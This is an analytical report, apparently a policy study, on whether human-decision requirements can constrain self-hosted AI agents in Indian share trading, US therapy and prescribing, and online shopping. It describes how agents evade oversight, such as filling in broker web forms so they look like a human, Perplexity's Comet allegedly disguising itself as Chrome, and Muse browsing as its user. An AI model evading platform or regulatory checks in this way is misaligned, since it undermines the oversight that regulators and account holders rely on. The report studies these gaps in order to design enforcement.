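In India, most retail trading algorithms have to run on the broker's servers so that the broker keeps control of risk management, according to NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). The exception is for investors SEBI calls "tech-savvy", who program their own algorithms. NSE requires them to host the program themselves, behind their own static IP address, so the rules in effect already have a category for self-hosted trading programs. These investors may also use a registered algorithm for a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents, but not for other investors.

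### Below ten orders a second

Self-developed algorithms need registration only if they exceed ten orders per second. Below that rate, orders carry a generic algorithm identifier that the exchange assigns, according to *NSE issues new compliance norms for retail algo trading*, a page by Groww, India's largest retail broker. The exchange can therefore see that a program sent the order, but it has no description of the program. Tiwari reports that brokers must disclose the tax number and client code of each self-coding client, so the exchange can still trace the order to a person.

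A self-hosted agent that reasons about each trade would not come near the threshold. The local model on the Mac averaged 31.5 seconds per query in the Stanford tests. At one query per order, it would send one order in the time the rules allow 315, or about 700 orders in NSE's trading day of six and a quarter hours. An agent could exceed the limit by writing a fast conventional program to trade for it, but it would then be deciding the strategy rather than each order.

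The threshold makes sense for its purpose, since a program that sends very few orders is unlikely to disrupt a market. Speed would not matter for a delegation limit, because a slow agent takes over a person's decision as completely as a fast one does. Lowering the threshold to zero would require every self-developed program to be registered, but registration suits programs with fixed rules, and an agent built on a language model may choose differently each morning depending on what it has read. SEBI would probably class such an agent as a "black box", an algorithm whose logic the user does not know and cannot replicate. Suppliers of black boxes have to register as research analysts, keep a research report on each algorithm and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes. It is hard to tell when an agent's logic has changed, and these duties fall on suppliers, not on an owner who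 runs an agent for herself.

NSE fears that the exception for self-coders is already being misused. In November 2026 the exchange warned brokers and algorithm suppliers against classing ordinary investors as tech-savvy to give them static IP access, according to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026). Brokers must now get an undertaking from each client they class as tech-savvy, in which the client confirms they are eligible and gives up recourse to the exchange's grievance process for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. A broker that fails to get it may have to pay ₹5,000 per client, up to a total of ₹100,000 (about $1,100). Because of the cap, a broker missing undertakings from 1,000 clients would pay only ₹100 for each. The undertaking also does little to settle who counts as a self-coder when an AI model wrote the code.

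Public figures on enforcement are sparse. NSE fines brokers ₹10,000 a day when orders lack the right identifier, and it rejects orders whose identification code is invalid. It publishes a list of approved suppliers and announces additions one at a time. NSE's *Algo Provider* (2026), for example, announced the addition of a Bangalore firm in July. These notices do not include the number of registered algorithms or refused applications, so they cannot show how often the framework stops anyone.

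### Whether the broker can tell who decided

India's National Stock Exchange (NSE) labels orders as algorithmic or non-algorithmic, a distinction the US rule does not make, but it assigns the label by the channel an order uses rather than by whether a program or a person placed it. NSE's *Corrigendum to “Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading”* (2025) requires an algorithmic code on every order sent through a client's API connection, and a non-algorithmic code on every order from the standard website or mobile screens, where people enter trades by hand. The table applies those codes to the order for 200 shares, as if the woman had an Indian account.

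| Who chose the trade | How the order reached the broker | NSE's label | Label matches the decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | She types it into the app | Not algorithmic | Yes |
| Owner | Her own script sends it through the API | Algorithmic | No |
| Agent | The agent sends it through the API | Algorithmic | Yes |
| Agent | The agent operates the broker's website | Not algorithmic | No |
| Agent | She copies the agent's choice into the app unread | Not algorithmic | No |

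The serious gap is in the fourth row, where an agent fills in the order form in a browser and looks to the exchange like a customer at a keyboard. NSE defines automated trading as software that generates orders without the need for manual entry. That arguably covers this agent, but its orders would still be labelled wrongly unless the broker noticed. Websites and mobile apps carried 26.2% of NSE's trading in shares in March 2026, based on figures in Business Standard's *Smart order routing gains traction, but overall adoption remains low* (2026), so this route is too busy to treat as marginal.

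Human intermediaries use the same gap. *NSE flags broker lapses in margin trading, client funds and cybersecurity* (Tiwari, 2026) describes NSE inspections covering October 2025 to March 2026, which found that some "authorised persons", who deal with clients on a broker's behalf, had obtained clients' user IDs and passwords and traded for them. These orders come from a genuine account with the right password, so inspectors can't find the problem by looking at the order alone. A self-hosted agent would be harder to find, because the account holder has no reason to complain about an agent she installed.

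The simplest further measure regulators could require of brokers would be to close client APIs to unapproved programs. That would block the agents in the third row of the table and push some of them into the fourth, where brokers would have to detect them by typing speed, mouse movements or login patterns. It would also block honest people in the second row, whose scripts only carry out their own decisions.

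A stronger measure would require the owner to confirm each order in a way that software can't easily imitate, such as a fingerprint on a registered phone. India's authentication rules are much weaker. They apply to API access, so one login can cover a day's orders, and a program that stores the secret behind a one-time code can generate the code itself. Confirming every order would partly build on current practice, since a June 2025 circular mentioned in EconoTimes' *India’s SEBI Develops Framework to Curb Broker Terminal Misuse, Pandey Says* (2026) already requires brokers to verify client orders before execution.

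Having to confirm each order would limit agents that trade a lot. At ten seconds each, confirming the 700 orders a day that the Mac could send would take the owner almost two hours. Confirming five orders a day would take less than a minute, but she could approve them without reading the agent's reasons, which would make confirmation a formality.

Enforcement is easier because a few companies serve most customers. Mint's *Sebi's algo rules spark race among brokers to build in-house strategies* (2026) gives market shares for Groww, Zerodha and Angel One that total 58.9% of active clients at Indian brokers in February 2026. A government would need the cooperation of a handful of firms that depend on their licences.

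Requiring a human decision on every order would shut down much of the market because licensed firms have already automated so much of their trading. According to Tiwari, algorithms accounted for 70% of NSE's turnover in equity derivatives, contracts whose value depends on share prices, in the year to March 2025. In March 2026, 44.3% of trading in shares themselves came from colocation, in which trading firms keep their servers in the exchange's building. Lawmakers would more likely accept human approval of the algorithm, as SEBI's process does, and require clients to confirm each order only if nobody has approved their programs.

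### Work that does not pass the broker

For execution and custody, g plausibly ranges from 50% to 95%, and the estimate uses 80%. The range assumes that the government orders brokers to enforce the limit. Under current rules, g would be close to zero because neither country requires brokers to check that a human made the decision. At the lower end, unapproved programs are banned from client APIs and brokers catch about half of the agents that try to get through. At the upper end, individual confirmation is required and backed by inspections. Custody is near the upper end because an agent cannot hold listed shares for anyone without a licensed firm. These figures are judgements, as no regulator has tried to enforce such a limit.

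Most analysis in finance happens before anyone places an order. The agent in Ohio read filings and compared companies on its user's own computer, and an analyst's agent can likewise build a valuation model or test a strategy on past prices. No outsider has to handle any of this work. A range of 0% to 10% for g seems reasonable here, with 5% as the working figure, to allow for models that auditors or regulators later examine.

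Some of this work would not break the limit, because a person who reads the agent's research and then decides on the trade has not delegated the decision. A strict check when an order is placed would therefore make much of the research behind it lawful, even if it blocked none of that research. Research or modelling that takes effect without an order would still break the limit, for example when a firm's agent sets the amount each department may risk or sends a client a report that no one at the firm has read.

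Selling advice to others generally requires a licence, but the licence is issued to the adviser. Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) reports that SEBI is preparing guidelines on AI in capital markets, amid concern about who is accountable when automated recommendations go wrong. Clients cannot tell how much of a recommendation the adviser read. Fear of losing the licence would discourage advisers from breaking the rules, which lowers v, but nothing blocks the advice before it reaches the client.

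The overall g for finance depends on how much of the financial work that local agents can do is execution and custody. If that share is 20%, g is also 20% (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5%). If it is 40%, g is 35%. The sector-by-sector estimate covers all of finance, which also includes banking and insurance and so has a much larger share of output than trading alone.

Private investors add little to either total. Value added excludes gains from rising share prices, and in this sector it comes mostly from the fees and services of financial firms. If every household let a local agent pick its shares, fund managers might lose fees, but the agents' trading profits would add nothing to GDP.

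### Trading without a broker

An agent can trade cryptocurrency without a licensed operator by using a decentralised exchange. On a centralised exchange, a company holds customers' money and matches their orders, combining the roles of a broker and a stock exchange. A decentralised exchange is a set of programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. A user signs a transaction with a cryptographic key, and the program swaps one token for another directly from the user's wallet. The user doesn't have to give a name or open an account. Any agent that holds the key can therefore trade, and no broker or exchange can require proof that a person made the decision. The companies that run websites for these exchanges can block visitors, but an agent can send its transaction directly to the blockchain.

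Decentralised exchanges accounted for 19.9% of spot volume (immediate purchases and sales) across centralised and decentralised exchanges in September 2026, up from 16% in January, according to CoinGecko data in CryptoPotato's *Pump and Uniswap Dominate 2026 Token Listings, Accounting for 83.6%* (2026). EconoTimes' *DEXs Accounted for 19.8% of Combined CEX and DEX Spot Volume* (2026) gives 19.8% for September, based on $279 billion on decentralised exchanges and $1.13 trillion on centralised ones. Some reports give 24.9%, which is decentralised volume as a percentage of centralised volume, not of the total.

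Decentralised exchanges gained share even though their volume appears to have fallen. CoinGecko's combined volume for the 20 largest exchanges fell from $1.21 trillion in January to $860.1 billion in September. If the percentages apply to those totals, decentralised volume fell from about $194 billion to $171 billion, and its share grew because centralised trading shrank faster. EconoTimes' *Decentralized-Exchange Volume Rises 18.59% to $52.42 Billion* (2026), which uses another data provider, reports a weekly figure for November equivalent to about $225 billion a month.

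These volumes show that a market with no broker can handle hundreds of billions of dollars a month, but they are a poor measure of how many people would use one to escape a delegation limit. People also use decentralised exchanges for other reasons, such as access to tokens that centralised exchanges don't list. The 11 largest decentralised exchanges listed more than 23.1 million tokens in 2026, over 4,900 times as many as the 11 largest centralised ones, according to CryptoPotato. Volume also differs from output. A program that swaps the same $1,000 back and forth 100 times creates $100,000 of volume but generates only fees.

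g is zero for the swap itself. But decentralised exchanges trade tokens, and most shares and bonds still change hands through brokers and conventional exchanges, so the 19.9% is not an estimate of the share of securities trading that could move beyond limits on delegation. To spend the proceeds in an ordinary shop, an owner usually has to change them into bank money through a licensed company, unless the shop accepts stablecoins, which are tokens that track a currency such as the dollar.

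## Therapy and prescribing under professional licences

States license both therapists and brokers, but a therapist's licence governs only who may offer therapy to others. People can therefore talk through a depression with a self-hosted AI agent, whereas investors need a broker to reach the stock exchange. Patients who need prescription drugs also depend on an intermediary, because a pharmacy has to dispense them.

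### What Illinois forbids

Illinois has one of the clearest limits on AI in therapy. Its *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly includes therapy through internet-based AI. The act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health.

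Licensed therapists may not let AI talk with clients therapeutically, make therapeutic decisions on its own, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan, but the therapist has to review and approve it. Only the treatment plan rule resembles the general limit assumed in this estimate, since it lets AI do the work if a human approves the result. The other rules apply even when a therapist is watching.

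Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping notes, finding referrals and analysing anonymised data. If they record or transcribe a session, they must tell the client in writing that they will use AI and for what purpose, and get explicit consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, with the amount depending on the harm done. IDFPR (2025) announced that it would have authority to investigate all suspected violations, but the Daily Herald reports that enforcement will depend on complaints. The department's secretary declined to discuss specific examples, so it was unclear whether a company could avoid the ban by putting a disclaimer on its website.

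There is little public evidence of enforcement. Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, a news aggregator page, reports that AI therapy providers such as Ash Therapy blocked users in Illinois until they knew what compliance required. This needs confirmation, but one would expect it from a company that can locate its users and that a regulator can identify and fine. Complaints may come from clients who discover that an agent wrote their therapist's messages, but not from people who set up the agent themselves.

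### Other states' laws and lawsuits

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont and Nevada alongside Illinois. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a guide from an app maker, counts six states with laws aimed at therapy chatbots. The guide adds Utah and omits Colorado and Maine, partly because it covers only statutes that Moen could read in official texts. It also counts eleven states, some of them among the six, with companion-chatbot laws that require crisis referrals and a disclosure that the user is talking to AI.

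Nevada's AB 406 and Tennessee's SB 1580 restrict AI from providing mental and behavioural health services, according to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*. In May 2026, New York's Senate passed S7263A, which would fine chatbot operators up to $15,000 a day and stop them from disclaiming liability by telling users they are talking to a machine. The bill still needed the Assembly's approval.

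On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies under its existing Medical Practice Act over "Emilie", a user-created character on the company's platform. Emilie allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave investigators a false licence number. The character had more than 45,000 user interactions by mid-April. The company responds that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer. Mondaq's *Character Flaw* describes similar actions elsewhere, including a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general against OpenAI and a Texas investigation of Meta AI Studio and Character.AI.

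All of these actions target companies that host a chatbot. If Pennsylvania wins, Character Technologies can remove Emilie for everybody at once. A user could then type a similar description into an open-weight model at home, and there would be no company to sue, because the model's developer published a general tool and did not advertise therapy. Someone who sold a ready-made "home therapist" program in Illinois would probably break the state's ban on advertising. However, Illinois exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and a free list of instructions for a general model might qualify.

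### How a prescription reaches the pharmacy

Suppose a man who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure has run out of refills. The model on his computer asks about side effects and his other medicines, and concludes that he should stay on the same dose. A careful doctor might agree, but he can't get the tablets on the model's recommendation alone. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals.

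A man who wants a drug renewed has to ask a licensed prescriber, who decides whether to renew it and, if so, sends the prescription to a pharmacy under the prescriber's own name. The pharmacist checks it, can call the prescriber with questions, and hands over the tablets. Both can lose their licences. The pharmacist can also check things that software cannot, such as the man's blood pressure (Drug Topics, 2026).

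A pharmacy is a stronger checkpoint than a broker because it already requires a licensed person's decision, whereas a broker checks only the account and the order. But the pharmacist can confirm only that a doctor authorised the drug, not that the doctor thought about it. A doctor could run a self-hosted agent over the day's renewal requests and sign whatever it recommended. Drugs that Americans can buy without a prescription, such as ibuprofen or loperamide, don't go through this check, so customers can act on a model's advice about them immediately.

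### Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions

Utah has allowed Doctronic, a health technology company, to automate the prescriber's part in renewing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. The licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises renewals, as long as the company keeps to the terms.

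A patient proves their identity through an outside verification service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software matches the name and looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from AI. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. It may renew only drugs on an agreed list, which had 191 entries according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

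Human review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians check every decision before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every decision after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement also protects clinicians who rely on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber". In the later phases, a doctor's name could therefore appear on a renewal that no doctor had read, and the state has promised not to treat this as unprofessional conduct.

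The state released results from the first five months, when physicians reviewed everything in advance. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It withheld approval in the other 28%, and physicians agreed with 69% of those decisions and called the rest overly cautious. The AI and the first reviewer agreed in about 85% of all cases. In about 6% of all cases, the AI would have renewed a drug but the first reviewer wanted more information.

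By a more lenient measure, at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time, but asking a second physician about the disputed cases can only raise the rate. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet after the system had run for about three months. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave had found potential vulnerabilities. The first phase was still running seven months after the January 2026 launch, so the results show how often doctors accept the AI's suggestions but not what happens when it acts alone.

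In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because physicians were still reviewing every refill. It pointed out that the board's role is advisory and that the state can modify or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks.

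Utah has since gone further. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three pilots the state announced in October. One, from Nolla Health, lets software issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams after scoring photographs of the patient's face. Two physicians review each prescription at first. To move to lighter review, the software must match physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and miss none of the cases that should have gone straight to a doctor.

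Other states may copy these pilots, but the pilots will not let self-hosted agents prescribe. Doctronic got its exemption by identifying its users, filing monthly reports and accepting that Utah could end the agreement at any time. A patient with high blood pressure who runs a model on his own computer cannot meet any of those conditions. Utah also cannot waive federal law, which requires prescriptions for certain drugs and has stricter rules for controlled substances.

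### What insurers pay for

Licensed providers also have an advantage because insurers pay them. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays doctors for each encounter according to the clinician's work, practice expenses and liability costs, and private insurers also generally reimburse licensed providers. An agent on a home computer can give advice but cannot bill for it, because the agent has no licence. A therapist who billed for sessions that an agent had conducted would risk a fraud case and the loss of their licence.

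Insurers are starting to pay for some software. In July 2026, Medicare proposed a separate payment category for software-based clinical services, starting with 21 billing codes for tools such as those that read electrocardiograms or retinal images. Hospitals would bill for these tools, so the change would not cover a model that a patient runs. Payment for AI that treats patients more independently is unsettled. Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, lists reimbursement among the questions the state still has to examine.

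Doctronic charges more for services that involve more licensed authority. A chat about symptoms is free and anonymous. A prescription renewal cost $4 at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, and a video visit with a licensed doctor costs $39.

Insurance rules make it harder to make money from therapy provided by an unlicensed agent, but they do not stop patients from using one and may even encourage it. A client who pays $150 a session out of pocket saves the full fee by talking to a model at home instead, and can stop seeing the therapist without anyone's approval.

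### How many people already ask chatbots

Surveys suggest that many people would want this kind of help. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 13.1% had used generative AI for mental-health advice. The share was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21. About two-thirds of the users sought such advice at least monthly, though that figure is based on only about 140 people. The survey did not cover older adults, who use more medical care.

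Doctronic claimed in its application to Utah that it had handled more than 14 million medical advice chats since September 2023 and served tens of thousands of people a day. The company was seeking permission to expand, so it had reason to choose impressive numbers, and the chat count does not show how many patients used the service.

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health use a service that a company hosts, such as ChatGPT. These figures therefore reflect demand for advice from AI, not the number of people who run a model themselves. If governments ordered companies to refuse such conversations, some users would stop asking, some would see a professional, and some would install a local model. Those who installed one would probably be fewer than those who use chatbots now, because installing a model takes effort and a good one needs an expensive computer.

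### Advice that has no price

GDP mostly counts what people sell. If a woman pays a therapist $150 for an hour, the payment adds to measured output, but if she talks to a model on her own computer instead, national accounts record only her purchases of the computer and electricity, not the value of the conversation. The work of cooking a meal at home is left out in the same way.

In an invented town, 200 people each see a therapist 20 times a year at $150 a session, for a total of 4,000 sessions and $600,000 of sales. Another 1,000 residents, who never saw a therapist, start talking to models on their own machines once a week. They have 52,000 conversations a year, or 93% of the town's total including therapy sessions, but measured output from therapy does not change. If 50 of the therapists' clients then switch to models on their own machines too, sales fall by $150,000, or a quarter, and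 the models' share of conversations rises to about 95%.

The 52,000 conversations are worth between zero and $7.8 million. The upper figure values each one at the $150 a therapist would have charged, and it is thirteen times what the town used to spend on therapy. But most of those residents would not have paid $150, and an hour with a local model may be worth much less than an hour with a good therapist, or do harm. The surveys cannot narrow the range much because they record whether people use chatbots, not what they would give up to keep them.

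The estimate of R counts paid sessions that local agents could replace, valued at their old price, and excludes conversations that nobody would have paid for. E is smaller still because it includes only providers who break the rules, such as a counselling service that secretly lets agents answer its clients. A person who asks their own model for advice and then decides what to do has broken no delegation limit, since a human made the decision and there was no customer. That person also hasn't offered therapy to the public in Illinois. Both numbers can stay small even if a great many people stop bringing their problems to other people, which is part of the loss of human involvement that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

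### How much of health care must pass a checkpoint

No single value of g fits health care, because some of the work consists of talk or text and some leads to a drug or a procedure. The figures below assume that governments order pharmacies, laboratories and insurers to require a human decision. The figures are judgements, because the evidence from Illinois and Utah does not measure how many attempts these checks stop.

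| Activity | Plausible range for g | Working figure |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and talk therapy | 0% to 15% | 5% |
| Diagnosis | 10% to 50% | 30% |
| Prescribing | 75% to 95% | 90% |
| Hands-on care | 90% to 100% | 95% |

The value for advice is near zero because advice doesn't have to pass through anyone else. The upper end of the range allows for therapy that insurers pay for and might audit. As with financial advisers, therapists' fear of losing their licences lowers v rather than affecting this value.

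The range is wider for diagnosis. A model can often suggest what is wrong from a description of symptoms, and that can be useful to a patient on its own. But scans and many laboratory tests need a clinician's order, and patients may need a licensed person's diagnosis to claim insurance or get time off work.

The lower end of the range for prescribing allows for doctors who sign an agent's recommendations without reading them and for websites that sell drugs without asking for a prescription. Patients who follow a model's advice on over-the-counter medicine are counted under advice.

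Software on a home computer cannot set a bone or wash a patient, so a, the share of the work that agents can do, is close to zero for hands-on care, and the value for that care hardly affects the estimate. The boundary between hands-on care and advice can shift, though. Expect Fitness, another of Utah's October pilots, uses AI to draft pelvic-floor exercise plans from a questionnaire, and licensed physical therapists review the plans at first. A patient could ask a local model for a similar plan and do the exercises at home, so that part of a physical therapist's work has the same low g as advice.

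## Online purchases and payments through platforms

A self-hosted agent has no AI company behind it, but it can't sell a camera or book a flight without other companies. They list the goods, move the money and deliver the parcel, and a government can give them orders, as it can pharmacies. How much this restrains agents depends on which companies a task requires and whether those companies can tell if a person made the decision.

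### What an agent needs from other companies

Suppose a man who restores old film cameras lets an agent on his own computer run the business. The agent looks up prices for similar cameras on other websites, sets a price and posts a listing on an online marketplace through his account. A buyer pays by card and a courier collects the parcel. When the buyer complains about a scratched lens, the agent offers a $40 refund. If they can't agree, the buyer could go to small claims court.

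The agent has used five kinds of outside infrastructure, and other work needs fewer of them.

| Infrastructure | Work that cannot avoid it | Work that can |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and proof of identity | Selling on a marketplace, advertising on a large platform, booking airline seats | Work for existing clients by email or phone |
| Money | Almost all paid work | Barter, or work paid in cash or cryptocurrency |
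| Other firms' data and websites | Comparing prices, booking travel, bidding for advertising space | Work on the client's own files |
| Physical delivery | Selling goods at a distance | Software, text and advice |
| Courts | Large deals between strangers | Small sales and repeat business |

The marketplace is the best placed of these to check, because it sees the listing, the price and the messages, while the courier knows only the weight and the address. If the man sells the next camera to a regular customer by email, the marketplace sees none of this, leaving only the payment and the parcel to check. If the customer collects it and pays cash, as in much untaxed trade, no company is involved.

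Courts, by contrast, act after the sale. A government could make a contract unenforceable if no human decided on it. A company buying a $2 million machine would then want evidence that a person had approved the terms, but hardly anyone who buys an $80 camera expects to sue. The risk of an unenforceable contract would discourage some sellers from breaking the limit, which lowers v, but it would not block their sales, so it adds little to g.

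### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI startup, is the best test so far of whether a platform can keep agents out. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for the user. According to the Ninth Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Comet runs on the user's machine, while the AI that directs the Assistant runs on Perplexity's servers. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to those servers and receives instructions back.

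Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon alleges that the trouble began in November 2024, when an earlier Perplexity tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon says it detected Comet in August 2025 and that Perplexity then released new versions to avoid detection. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter dated October 31, Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. It wanted the agent to identify itself in its user-agent string, a label that software sends when it requests a web page. Amazon could have used that label to block the agent.

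Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year. As losses, Amazon cited the hours its employees had spent building tools to block Comet. Perplexity called the suit an attempt to protect advertising that agents cannot see, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

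Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a precedent that favored Amazon. In a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures, the Ninth Circuit held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users shared their passwords with it. On March 9, 2026, the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the Assistant from the store, though the judge had indicated at a hearing that it was a close call. Law360 reported on March 17 that the Ninth Circuit had paused the order during the appeal.

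On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read as a person or a company, and they classed the Assistant as a tool. They concluded that the shopper, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because only the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon. Receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not count as entering Amazon's servers. The judges said the 2016 case did not settle the matter, because the court had then assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook and considered only whether it had permission. They also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

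The ruling covers only access under two computer-crime laws, on the facts in the record. The judges left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the decision in place on September 10, after Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel.

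Amazon then rewrote its complaint. The new version, filed on September 21, relies on contract law, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. It also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the case. The judge dropped some claims but let those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, without deciding who is right, Eslinger (2026) reported on December 1 in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

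### Why the location of the model hardly matters

Throughout the case, Amazon and Perplexity argued about who may operate a shopper's account. If an open-weight model on the shopper's computer replaced Perplexity's servers, Amazon would receive the same page requests from the same browser and account. The agent would be in a stronger legal position because Amazon could sue only its own customer, whom the Ninth Circuit has already described as the one doing the accessing.

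Amazon can still act against customers through its terms of service. On September 20, 2026, it blocked Muse, a personal agent from Meta, and showed shoppers a message that an unauthorised AI agent had violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) notes that this agreement binds the shopper, not Meta. Amazon also publishes a robots.txt file listing the automated visitors it wants to keep out, but it could not list Muse by name because Meta had not published one. The file also can't enforce its rules. Muse uses an ordinary browser, and Meta had told users that its browsing would appear as their own activity.

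Amazon found a way to recognise an agent that sent no label, but it would have a harder time with a self-hosted one. Thousands of people use a product like Muse, so a retailer can look for similar behaviour across their accounts. The retailer can also contact the company behind the product, and Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its store from Muse. If one person runs an agent from a home connection and it buys three things a week, there is no pattern across accounts to find and no company to contact. Amazon could still ask for a fingerprint before each order, but it would have to ask every customer, and retailers dislike anything that makes people abandon a purchase.

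The dispute is also a poor guide to how a platform would behave under a delegation limit, because Amazon, which has its own agent, was not trying to keep humans in charge of shopping. AdExchanger's *Amazon Muses On A New Agentic Shopping Policy; Google Offers Some Transparency* (2026) reports that Amazon and Meta are discussing a deal to let Muse in, and that the talks depend on search results and advertising, a business worth more than $68 billion to Amazon. Walmart and Best Buy have signed up as Muse partners. A limit would require all of them to turn away agents they currently want.

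*Delegation Rights* (2026), by Zhang and Xu, models this conflict as a question of who should decide whether an account holder may use an automated agent for things she is already allowed to do by hand. If the platform decides, it can wait until users and agent developers have spent money adapting to its site and then threaten to shut them out. Users and developers expect this and invest too little, which economists call a hold-up problem. If the user decides, investment recovers, but the developer bears only part of the harm when an agent overloads the site or leaks other people's data, so it spends too little on safety. Zhang and Xu propose requiring platforms to admit agents that meet verifiable standards, such as keeping an audit trail and letting the user revoke access, and allowing them to refuse the rest. Their simulations illustrate the model and do not estimate the effects of any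 real dispute.

A government that wanted to enforce a delegation limit could use certification, with human approval as one of the standards. Self-hosted agents would be difficult to certify because their owners can change the software after inspection. Refusing uncertified agents works only if the platform can recognise them. In Zhang and Xu's model, control by users is more attractive when workarounds are effective, and an agent that looks like its owner to the platform is an effective workaround.

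### Agents at the checkout

Card networks are building systems to identify agents too. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in 2025, an approved agent cryptographically signs its requests, and the shop checks the signature against keys that Visa lists. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives each one a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent and within limits the cardholder sets. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds a signed record, called a mandate, of what the user authorised.

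These schemes help agents prove that they are agents, but they do not detect one that types its owner's card number into an ordinary checkout form without identifying itself. To enforce a delegation limit, a card network would have to ask the cardholder to confirm every unsigned payment, for instance in a banking app. This is practical, since European rules already require two forms of authentication for many online payments, though they allow exemptions for small sums. But as with share orders, the cardholder could approve the payment without knowing why the agent chose that shop.

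A larger problem is that payment checks apply to the buyer, while most of the work that a delegation limit would cover is done by sellers. In the camera business, the bank can ask the buyer whether he meant to pay $80, but nobody asks the seller whether a person or an agent set the price, wrote the description or decided on the refund. A card network knows the seller's name and sales, and could close the account of a seller caught breaking the law, but the payments contain no evidence of the violation.

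Opening a bank account in an agent's own name would be harder. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, a chapter on financial infrastructure for AI agents, Gong (2026) notes that in traditional finance an agent has to open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks, obtain permissions and have liability allocated before it can do business with anyone. A self-hosted agent does not need its own account, since its owner already has one. Banks would also have to examine their own systems. Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 55% of UK financial firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, although few were fully autonomous.

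### Payments in stablecoins

Agents can also pay each other without a bank or card. Gong describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that builds stablecoin payments into ordinary web requests. When an agent requests a dataset from a website, such as weather data, the site returns a price. The agent signs a payment from its cryptocurrency wallet and the site sends the data, without anyone having to open an account. Gong expects decentralised finance, where software can already trade from a wallet, to be the first testing ground for such agents.

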